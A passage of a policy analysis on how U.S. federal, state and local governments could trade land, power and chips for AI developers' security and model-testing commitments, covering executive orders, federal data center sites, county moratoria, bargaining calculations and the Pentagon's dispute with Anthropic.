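- Tenants would follow "technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain, and physical security". The standards would protect model weights as well as buildings and equipment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute would choose them.
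- The owner or operator of a frontier data center would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations on AI models", in order to assess their "national-security or other significant risks".
- Tenants would report who was financing the project and limit the role of anyone the government considered a security risk.
- Tenants would help the government assess what the models meant for national security, and would sell it access to them at market rates or better.
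- Tenants would obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, and would pay all the costs, including a market rent.

The testing condition applied to any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so a developer couldn't avoid it by training a model elsewhere and using the federal site only to serve customers. But developers only had to agree to cooperate. The order did not require a model to pass any test, and it gave the government no power to delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models, so this condition would have added little for them. The security standards could have been a much greater burden, depending on what NIST chose.

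The order also required whoever owned or operated the data center to sign. If that was the developer's landlord, the landlord would have needed a clause in the lease to make the developer cooperate.

### Special Compute Zones

The Institute for Progress proposed a bigger bargain in 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. It wanted the federal government to create "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW, about fifty times the size of the largest then running. The zones could be on federal land, where local authorities have little control, or near nuclear plants, retiring coal plants or good geothermal sites. The government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits, partly by using the Defense Production Act. In return, AI and computing companies would have to commit to protecting their technology from foreign governments.

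IFP argues that a developer that spends money and time on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Defending a model against the best state-backed hackers is expensive and takes expertise that private companies generally lack. If someone steals the model, much of the harm falls on the public, since a thief can run it for far less than it cost to train. Each developer therefore spends less on security than the country needs. IFP calls this a market failure and thinks faster access to energy is the most valuable thing the government can offer to correct it.

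The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay costs about $5 billion per gigawatt, so opening a 5 GW cluster a year early would be worth about $25 billion. A developer that had to spend, say, $3 billion on security to get into a zone would still gain about $22 billion.

The offer has no effect on a developer that doesn't need the zone. A rival with gas turbines on private land could get power just as soon without spending the $3 billion, which would again put the developer inside the zone at a disadvantage. The offer is also worth little to a developer that is short of chips, as many were in 2026. And it addresses only the risk of theft, so a developer could guard a model perfectly and still release it without adequate tests.

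IFP argued that Biden's order lacked a full plan for speeding up permits and easing the turbine shortage, insisted on clean power when gas was the realistic choice for the next few years, and set security requirements too weak to stop a determined foreign government.

### President Trump's order of July 2025

President Trump addressed IFP's complaints about permits and gas but took the opposite approach to IFP's on security. On July 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which revokes Biden's order.

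The new order covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories they depend on. The Commerce Department must offer financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Agencies must look for ways to shorten environmental reviews. The Interior and Energy Departments must offer sites to developers after consulting industry, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases.

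The order contains no requirements on model weights or model testing. Its only security condition for land applies to military bases, where leases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", meaning protection of the base.

The order does not stop agencies from writing stricter terms into leases, but they are no longer instructed to do so for AI safety. The Energy Department began asking for bids only in September 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's terms, so no developer ever had to decide whether a federal site was worth the security and testing that Biden wanted.

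### Who has the public sites

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025 and then chose four to offer first, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The largest project so far is at a fifth site, a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. The Army and Air Force have also offered land. The table gives the latest reported status of seven of these sites.

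| Site | Company chosen | Planned data center | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy) | SB Energy | 10 GW | Under development, mostly on private land nearby |
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Power contract needs state approval |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | Amentum | 1 GW | Chosen to negotiate a lease |
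| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Energy) | None | None | Department turned down bids for now |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | Size not announced | Conditional selection |
| Dugway, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | Size not announced | Conditional selection |
| Arnold, Tennessee (Air Force) | None | None | No bids |

Progress has been much slower than Biden's timetable. Paducah should be complete in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). At Oak Ridge, the department asked for proposals in October 2025 and received some by the December deadline. By August 2026 it was turning them down to concentrate on completing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said the department hadn't ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

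The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) says the Army's two selections begin exclusive negotiations. The investment firm Carlyle would get about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. The leases would run for 50 years, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

The Air Force had less success. In October 2025 it offered land at five bases for up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. It had picked the bases partly for their infrastructure. Yet nobody submitted a proposal for Arnold Air Force Base by the May 29 deadline, Miller writes in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. Miller doesn't give a reason. One failed offer proves little about the other bases, but it is what one would expect if developers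 can easily find empty land but are short of other things.

### Across the fence at Portsmouth

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing land at Portsmouth to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, for a 10 GW campus. In August, OpenAI said it would lease about 8 GW of the campus for 20 years (Forster, 2026). Those 8 GW are equivalent to more than a quarter of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025.

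Most of the campus will probably be outside federal land. SB Energy had already secured options on private land around the old plant. Its application for fast-track federal permitting, *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, places the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) cites a later filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that describes 17 buildings under contract, a substantial majority of them outside the Energy Department's property. The old plant is still undergoing a long cleanup of radioactive and other contamination, which may be one reason to build next door.

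The federal lease gave the Energy Department limited leverage. If the department had insisted on model testing in return for its land, SB Energy could have refused and built the whole campus on neighboring land. The department could have bargained only with whatever made its own land better than that alternative.

The federal government had more valuable things to offer at Portsmouth than land. A trade agreement with Japan provides $33.3 billion for the project's gas plants, and SB Energy says the Commerce Department awarded this money. In June 2026, the Permitting Council (2026), the federal body that coordinates large permits, gave the project fast-track status and described the campus as a data center for training frontier AI. Officials could have made the money or the fast-track status conditional on security and testing, wherever the campus was built.

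Portsmouth looks a lot like one of IFP's zones. It is larger than 5 GW, and the government has contributed public land, finance for power plants and help with permits. The Energy Department's published terms don't include the security commitments that IFP wanted in return, though a lease can also contain private terms.

### What a federal lease leaves undone

A lease gives a developer the right to use the land. It can save the developer from assembling parcels from many owners, and on some federal sites it comes with roads, water and an old grid connection. The developer still has to find power, get through reviews and raise the money.

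Power is the main problem at Portsmouth. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, mostly from the existing grid, and the rest depends on new plants and transmission lines. Salley found state applications for a gas plant of up to 1.77 GW, less than a fifth of what the full campus would need, and a proposal for a 33-mile pipeline. The Energy Department advertises Paducah's existing transmission capacity, but NextEra plans to build 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries there. The contract for electric service also needs approval from Kentucky's utility regulator, which is independent of the Energy Department.

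Federal ownership of a site can add to the reviews. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), a guide from the law firm Perkins Coie, says that the government may keep inspection rights and that projects must often meet federal environmental and security rules throughout construction and operation. The U.S. Army says that nobody will start building on its land until all environmental reviews are complete and the required federal, state and local permits are in place.

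Inspection rights burden a developer, but they would help a government enforce a safety commitment. A landlord that already has the right to enter a building to check its fire safety or cleanup work could more easily add a check on how the tenant protects model weights.

Building on private land does not avoid federal review either. SB Energy's construction would fill streams and wetlands, so the company needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which it applied for in May 2026. Wildlife officials are also considering the effects on bats. The federal government can therefore still delay the project next door, but on grounds of water and wildlife protection.

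At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 8 GW would cost about $400 billion to build. SB Energy says it expects no federal financing for the data centers themselves. Nvidia, which will supply the chips, agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and to provide credit support for the land, power and construction. That gives Nvidia a say in whether the campus goes ahead. OpenAI can't replace what Nvidia provides by going to a neighboring landowner, as it could with the Energy Department's land.

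Little of this exists yet. SB Energy's filings list two Texas projects as under construction and the others, including Portsmouth, as still "under development", according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). The company had planned to start building at Portsmouth in October 2026. Late that month, Salley found an approved permit for construction stormwater, but no proof in public records that full-scale work had begun.

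### What the government got for its land

The Energy Department obtained commitments from SB Energy to pay for a faster cleanup of the old plant and for $4.2 billion of new transmission equipment. The company has also promised $40 million to nearby communities. In emergencies, the campus will cut its electricity use or supply backup power to the local grid. The company will pay for its power plants and lines whether or not it uses them, in keeping with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

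The terms elsewhere are similar. At Paducah, the developers plan to build more generation and storage than the data center needs and send the surplus to the regional grid. The Air Force wants rent in cash or in kind. Arnold Air Force Base also wants first refusal on the electricity during a blackout if a tenant builds its own power plant, according to the base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*.

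These are real gains, and some would have been hard to get from a developer on private land. The developer of an ordinary data center, for example, would have no reason to pay for cleaning up a uranium plant. The gains also show that officials know how to attach conditions to a lease, and that they chose to ask for cleanup, power and money.

### Pike County's price

Portsmouth's local government has its own demands. On November 18, 2026, Pike County (2026) published its proposed terms for SB Energy and invited comments from residents. The project's buildings would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, the company would pay $1.5 billion to schools, townships and the county if it built all 17 buildings. The county also wants $300 million during construction, in return for exempting building materials from sales tax, and guaranteed payments of $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion to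 replace part of the sales tax on computing equipment.

These payments add up to about $4 billion over some 15 years. OpenAI's 8 GW would rent for about $80 billion a year at Patel's price, so the county is asking for around 0.3% of the rent. Much of the $4 billion replaces taxes the company would otherwise owe. It is still a very large sum for a rural county, and a county that needs schools and roads has little reason to use its bargaining power to seek tests for biological risks.

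OpenAI also promised the county that it would spend $40 million of its own money on local projects and publish a yearly report on local hiring, water and energy use, and community investment. Reporting is one of the least burdensome safety commitments a government could ask for, and OpenAI offered this public report without any law requiring it. The report will cover the campus but not the models OpenAI trains there.

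### Bans on new data centers

Other local governments have refused to bargain. Anderson and Roane counties in Tennessee, which contain Oak Ridge, adopted two-year moratoria on data centers in 2026. New York has a one-year pause on permits for the largest data centers, and Texas has a freeze on new grid connections.

The opposition is mostly about local effects. Pounds describes complaints about electricity, water, the environment and the impact on consumers. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group in Knoxville, has called for an 18-month national moratorium to give governments time to write rules on "transparency, pollution, cost, and risk". Forster reports similar worries in Ohio about water and electricity bills.

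A moratorium is a poor tool for getting safety commitments, even though it withholds the site completely. A two-year ban ends after two years whatever a developer does. To gain leverage, a county would have to exempt developers that met its conditions, and it would have to be the only good place to build. The Tennessee bans don't even cover the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules.

Courts limit how local governments use their power to refuse projects, but allow them to pause construction. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners demanded compensation for a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban does not automatically entitle owners to compensation, but suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of bans longer than a year. A two-year ban on data centers could survive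 under that reasoning, and a developer might do better to argue that the county had exceeded its powers under state law.

Conditions on a permit face a different test. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that a government that demands land in return for a building permit must show that the demand is connected to the project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. A promise to test an AI model isn't land, so these cases may not apply directly. But they reflect the usual purpose of planning law, which is to manage a building's effects on its surroundings. A county could easily defend a limit on water use, but it would struggle to explain why a zoning board should judge whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

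Senator Bernie Sanders has backed a federal moratorium on new AI data centers, citing lost jobs and the dangers of AI itself as well as electricity bills. No national moratorium was in effect in late August 2026, according to Pounds. A national ban would be much harder to avoid than a county's, because a developer would have to leave the country. If Congress passed one, a developer could not avoid it by accepting tests or better security unless the law allowed exemptions.

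For now, the Trump administration is turning over large areas of federal land for data centers, partly to overcome growing local opposition, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Each new county ban makes federal land a little more valuable to developers. If enough places banned data centers, federal leases could become scarce enough for the government to impose the conditions that Biden wrote. They are not that scarce in Pike County, where officials are negotiating a price and private land is for sale beside the federal site.

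## Working out how much a government can ask for, and when

Governments have traded access to chips, power and land mostly for money, investment and help with the grid, and rarely for commitments about AI models. Whether they could have asked for more depends on what each side would lose without a deal.

### The most a developer will give and the least a government will take

A developer's ceiling is the gap between what access is worth to it (V) and what its best alternative is worth (A). If a commitment costs the developer C:

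highest C = V − A

A government has little leverage over a developer that could do almost as well elsewhere. If a grid connection is worth $3 billion to the developer and building in the next state would be worth $2.9 billion, the government can ask for concessions worth at most $100 million.

The government has a limit too. Let G be what it gains if the project goes ahead, before counting any commitment. G includes taxes, jobs and computing capacity, minus harms such as higher electricity bills, and refusing the project means giving it up. If the commitment is worth S to the government, it should agree whenever G + S is above zero, so the least it will accept is:

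lowest S = −G

Suppose a data center would bring a state $100 million in taxes and raise its residents' bills by $300 million. The state's net gain, G, is minus $200 million, so it should refuse unless the developer's commitment is worth at least $200 million to it. If the taxes came to $500 million, G would be plus $200 million. The state would then rather have the data center with no conditions than lose it, and a developer that knows this can offer nothing and wait.

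A bargain is possible when a commitment costs the developer less than its ceiling and is worth more to the government than its floor. The cost to the developer can be very different from the value to the government. For example, sharing safety test results might cost a developer a few million dollars and be worth far more to a government that would otherwise know nothing about the model. Where the two sides settle within the range depends on who can wait longer and what each knows about the other. Developers have reason to exaggerate how good their alternatives are, so what they spend on workarounds is better evidence than what they say in a negotiation.

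A commitment is also worth less to the government if nobody can check it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use their chips, so that auditors can verify a promise to slow down. It argues that the basic version of this method is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

### Costs that money doesn't measure

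Dean and Larsen also show why the cost of a commitment can be hard to estimate in dollars. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts research on making models more capable from 66% of its computing to 20%. A developer with 1 GW would move 0.46 GW to other work, and might earn more for a while if it used that capacity to serve paying customers.

If the developer limited its research while its rivals kept theirs at 66%, it could fall behind them and lose customers, staff and investors, and no saving on electricity would make up for that. It would lose much less if every rival accepted the same limit. A government that can bind all the leading developers at once can therefore ask each of them for more than a government that controls one site can.

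Other commitments also burden developers. Outside testers may learn trade secrets, and a test that takes three weeks can delay a release. A developer may also resist a small request because it expects a larger one next year.

Some developers give up almost nothing by making the same commitment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing. The company also plans to bring in outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It did not ask for chips or power in return. If a government offered Anthropic a grid connection in exchange for the same promises, it would mainly make them harder for the company to abandon. The government would gain more by offering that trade to a developer that objected to them.

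### A year without power for Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives enough detail about one deal to work out an upper limit on what a government could ask for. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to buy just over 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal will own the equipment and lease it to Anthropic for five years. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will house it in five new data centers.

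Imagine that the sites had to wait a year for power and that a government could end the wait. The calculation needs five assumptions:

1. The equipment costs $34.5 billion. That is the size of the debt, and the purchase price could be higher.
2. It loses its value evenly over the five years and is worth nothing afterwards.
3. All of it has arrived, and none of it can run until the power does.
4. Anthropic has to keep paying the lease while the equipment is idle.
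5. Nothing else is missing, so the equipment starts running as soon as the government gives its approval.

A year of waiting would waste roughly $7 billion ($34.5 billion divided by five). That is between the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of about $5 billion for a year's delay to a gigawatt and Patel's $10 billion for a year's rent. Interest would add almost $1.8 billion a year, counting only the $28.5 billion of the debt for which Epoch AI gives exact rates.

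The lost revenue would probably be larger. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at "tens of billions of dollars" a year per gigawatt. A rough check gives about $20 billion, since Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $47 billion by May 2026 and Patel estimated that it had 2 to 2.5 GW early that year. An extra gigawatt might earn less than the average one, and some of its capacity would go to research. The lost revenue should not be added to the $7 billion, because Anthropic would have paid for the equipment out of that revenue. The $7 billion is better read as a cautious estimate of what the year is worth, since Anthropic would be unlikely to lease equipment that it expected to earn less than it cost.

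Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing capacity that was ready to use, renting all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium.

Small changes to the assumptions lower the ceiling quickly:

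| Case | Changed assumption | Most Anthropic would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | None | $6.9 billion |
| On-site power | Turbines start after three months and cost $0.5 billion extra | $2.2 billion |
| Space elsewhere | Half the equipment can run in other buildings at no extra cost | $3.5 billion |
| Gradual delivery | The equipment arrives evenly over the 12 months | $3.5 billion |
| Site already connected | The site has all the power it needs | Zero |

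If on-site turbines cut Anthropic's twelve-month delay to three months, it loses about $1.7 billion worth of use and pays $0.5 billion (an invented figure) for the turbines. A grid connection today would save it both sums, so the most the government could ask for is about $2.2 billion. If the same government could also deny the turbines an air permit, that ceiling would go back up to $6.9 billion.

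The lenders accepted the equipment as collateral, and if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold. This arrangement makes sense only if the equipment can work in more than one place. The five sites will have a total of 1,428 MW of capacity for computing equipment. If the largest, with 430 MW, were late, the other four would still have 998 MW, which could be almost enough for the whole order if they were finished and had no other use planned. A government that controlled only the largest site might then have very little to bargain with.

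**Gradual delivery** is closer to the actual plan. The lenders expect to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Early in a delay, little of the equipment would be idle. Anthropic could reduce the loss further if its contracts let it postpone later deliveries.

**An existing connection** makes another one worthless, but Anthropic would still lose the full $6.9 billion if someone cut it off for a year.

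The most a government can ask for also depends on who is negotiating. TeraWulf is building 378 MW at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, with $3.2 billion of debt at 7.75% interest. A year's delay would cost TeraWulf about $250 million in interest, plus lost rent from Fluidstack. Equipment for 378 MW would lose about $2.6 billion in value over the same year. A regulator that bargained only with TeraWulf could fail to capture most of the connection's value, unless Anthropic or Fluidstack joined the talks or paid TeraWulf to accept the conditions.

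Governments can also offer financial help, but its value also depends on what the developer already has. Broadcom promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supported and 8.5% on the part that it did not. On $24 billion, that difference is worth up to $660 million a year, though some of it arises because the supported debt gets repaid first. A government guarantee would have been worth a similar amount if Anthropic had had no other, but it would have added almost nothing to the one Broadcom had already provided.

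### Four periods compared

The table applies the calculation to each period of shortage. "Leverage" here means leverage over American developers unless it says otherwise.

| Period | Scarce input | Who controls it | Developer's alternative | Government leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | GPUs and chip packaging | TSMC and Nvidia | Waiting, or renting at high prices | Low at home; high over foreign buyers who need export licenses |
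| 2025 | Grid connections and powered sites for some, chips for others | Utilities, grid operators and state regulators for power; TSMC for chips | On-site gas or another state | Moderate over developers short of power |
| 2026 | Advanced wafers and memory for many, power for others | TSMC and three memory makers; utilities and states | Renting capacity from other companies | Low over chips; moderate over power; high over Gulf buyers |
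| 2027–28 (expected) | Wafers and memory, then grid power | The same manufacturers; then utilities and states | On-site generation | Possibly high where a government can refuse both grid and on-site power |

Access was worth billions of dollars in all four periods, so the differences in government leverage come from who controlled access and what alternatives the developer had.

The last row is a forecast that depends on demand for AI continuing to grow. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that developers want most of their on-site plants running by 2027 or 2028, while utilities' dates for grid power often slip toward 2030. A developer with its own plant would therefore lose little if a utility made it wait. A developer that could get neither on-site nor grid power would lose about two years, or $14 billion per gigawatt at the rate in the basic case.

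In 2027–28, air permits and gas pipelines could give a government more leverage than grid connections. But a legislature would first have to let the agencies that approve those permits and pipelines ask about AI models.

### Can a government that wants data centers refuse one?

The Trump administration and many states want data centers built quickly. For them, G is large and positive, so blocking a project would hurt the government too. If an official threatened to block one, the developer could reasonably expect the official to give in.

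This is a serious problem when one developer negotiates with one government, but scarcity makes it smaller. Suppose a region can connect 500 MW next year and three developers each want all of it. If the state turns down the one that refuses outside testing, another will take the 500 MW and bring similar taxes and jobs. The state gives up very little, because it is only deciding who goes first. It would need a new statute to choose between developers based on whether they accept outside testing.

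The threat would fail if all three developers jointly refused testing, as one would expect from Emerson's theory. It would also fail if one of them offered the state something it wanted more, such as a new power plant.

A legislature can make refusal more credible by taking the decision away from officials. If the law allows only developers who accept testing to connect, officials can't make exceptions. But legislatures can also change their minds, and an administration can decline to enforce a rule, as happened with the diffusion rule on chip exports. The bans in New York and Tennessee show that some governments are willing to refuse data centers.

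### Developers that already have capacity

OpenAI had 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW by then. Neither company needs a government's permission to keep using the capacity it already has.

AI developers have also reserved much of what they will need. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

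After a developer signs a lease, the data center can still take time to start running, because the owner may be waiting for a substation or a permit. Developers' existing capacity is also only a small part of what they want. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI would have to add more than four-fifths of it after the end of 2025.

The objection does limit what a government can ask. A developer that rejects the conditions loses its growth but keeps its present business, so a government can't ask for more than that growth is worth to the developer. If demand for AI fell, the growth would be worth nothing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments remain. If demand fell, Anthropic would therefore be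 trying to get rid of capacity.

Developers can also grow without new data centers by renting capacity from other companies, as Anthropic did from xAI. There is a lot for them to bid for, because at the end of 2025 the five AI developers with the most computing capacity probably had less than half of the world's total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%.

The two companies may not be able to keep growing quickly by gaining share. Epoch AI imagines that they start with a 20% share and grow a third faster than the industry, which would give them about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then, they could grow quickly only if somebody built more data centers, so governments would have more to offer them.

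### Efficient training and growing demand

Better algorithms could let a developer train a frontier model with far fewer chips, and so with less need for anyone's permission. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published supporting figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), a response to OpenAI's proposal that developers use a measure of early training to decide when to slow down. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

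President Biden's reporting rule, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

A training run of that size needs far less than a gigawatt. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If each chip sustains 40% of that, 25,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in just under four months. By Parshall's figure for H100s with their cooling, they would draw about 40 MW, well below the 75 MW at which most of the Texas law on large customers starts to apply.

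On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring chips (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and that the strongest ones could have used more. He guessed that one of them used about three times as much.

But developers have not responded to better algorithms by buying less computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The training figure covers finished models but leaves out earlier experiments and the work of serving customers afterwards, and Anthropic needs large amounts of capacity for both.

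Serving customers has become more efficient as well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Even so, the price of renting GPUs rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Greater efficiency makes more uses of AI worthwhile, and so far the extra demand has exceeded the savings.

A government should therefore distinguish between what a company needs and what training a single model needs. A developer that wants to serve hundreds of millions of people still needs gigawatts, and it might accept conditions to get them. Somebody who only wants to train one dangerous model needs much less, and less each year. Conditions on large sites would work better if they covered everything the developer trains, at any site, whatever the size of the training run.

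### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that can demand safeguards can also demand that developers remove them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two then disagreed about how the military could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

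When Anthropic refused to relax its terms, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which bars the military from using Claude and stops contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. A federal appeals court upheld the decision 2–1 in September 2026. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk and noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In August, a judge in San Francisco had ruled that a separate designation under a different law was unlawful.

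Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The Pentagon was withholding its own business from Anthropic and had no control over the company's chips or electricity. The contract was worth less than half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of May 2026, although losing contractors as customers would add to the cost. Anthropic could afford to refuse, but refusing would have been much harder if the same officials had also controlled a grid connection worth $7 billion.

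Governments can put pressure on developers with or without safety conditions, as the Pentagon did, but a new power to withhold electricity would give them a stronger threat, so it would be better to limit what officials may ask for. A statute could list the permitted conditions, such as outside testing and protection for model weights, and prohibit any others.

The laws that stop utilities from rewarding a developer for testing its models also stop them from punishing one for restricting military use. A legislature that wants to allow the reward should be careful not to allow the punishment too. It should probably also put a civilian regulator with a narrow mandate in charge, since the appeals court largely left it to the president and the Pentagon to balance national-security risks.

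### Agreeing terms before the power flows

A developer's alternatives change as its project advances. Before it chooses a site, it can compare several states, and a refusal by one of them may delay it by only a few months. Once it has ordered equipment and started building, it has much more to lose. In the basic case above, each year of waiting costs about $7 billion. After the power comes on, the government no longer has a connection to offer.

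The government's leverage is therefore greatest after the developer has spent its money and before the site has power. Waiting until then to announce new demands would be a mistake, because other developers would learn to avoid that government and lenders would charge more for the risk. Investors lent about $15.2 billion for Anthropic's five sites before construction began, and an extra percentage point of interest on that sum would cost about $150 million a year.

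It makes more sense for a government to publish its conditions before developers choose their sites, have developers sign them before building, and withhold power until they have done what they promised. Announcing the terms early gives up some leverage, because a developer that dislikes them can still go elsewhere. A national government loses less than a state does, since leaving the country is harder than moving to another state.

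Once a data center is running, the government can enforce a developer's promise only by threatening to take something away. Cutting off the power would interrupt customers' services and put jobs at risk, and it could leave lenders unpaid. The government has more to lose by refusing now than it did before construction, so the threat is less believable. Regulators in Memphis didn't stop xAI even when it was running turbines without a permit.

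Large sites often receive power in steps, which lets a government keep some leverage for longer. If a 1 GW site gets 200 MW at a time, each step is worth about $1.4 billion a year in the basic case. Inspectors could check the developer's security before allowing the next step. After the last step, the government would need another penalty, such as a deposit that the developer loses if it breaks its promise.

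Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub. A safety condition attached to a 20-year agreement could cover several generations of models not yet designed. If a government lets a developer sign such an agreement in 2026 without conditions, it may have no more electricity to offer that site until 2046.
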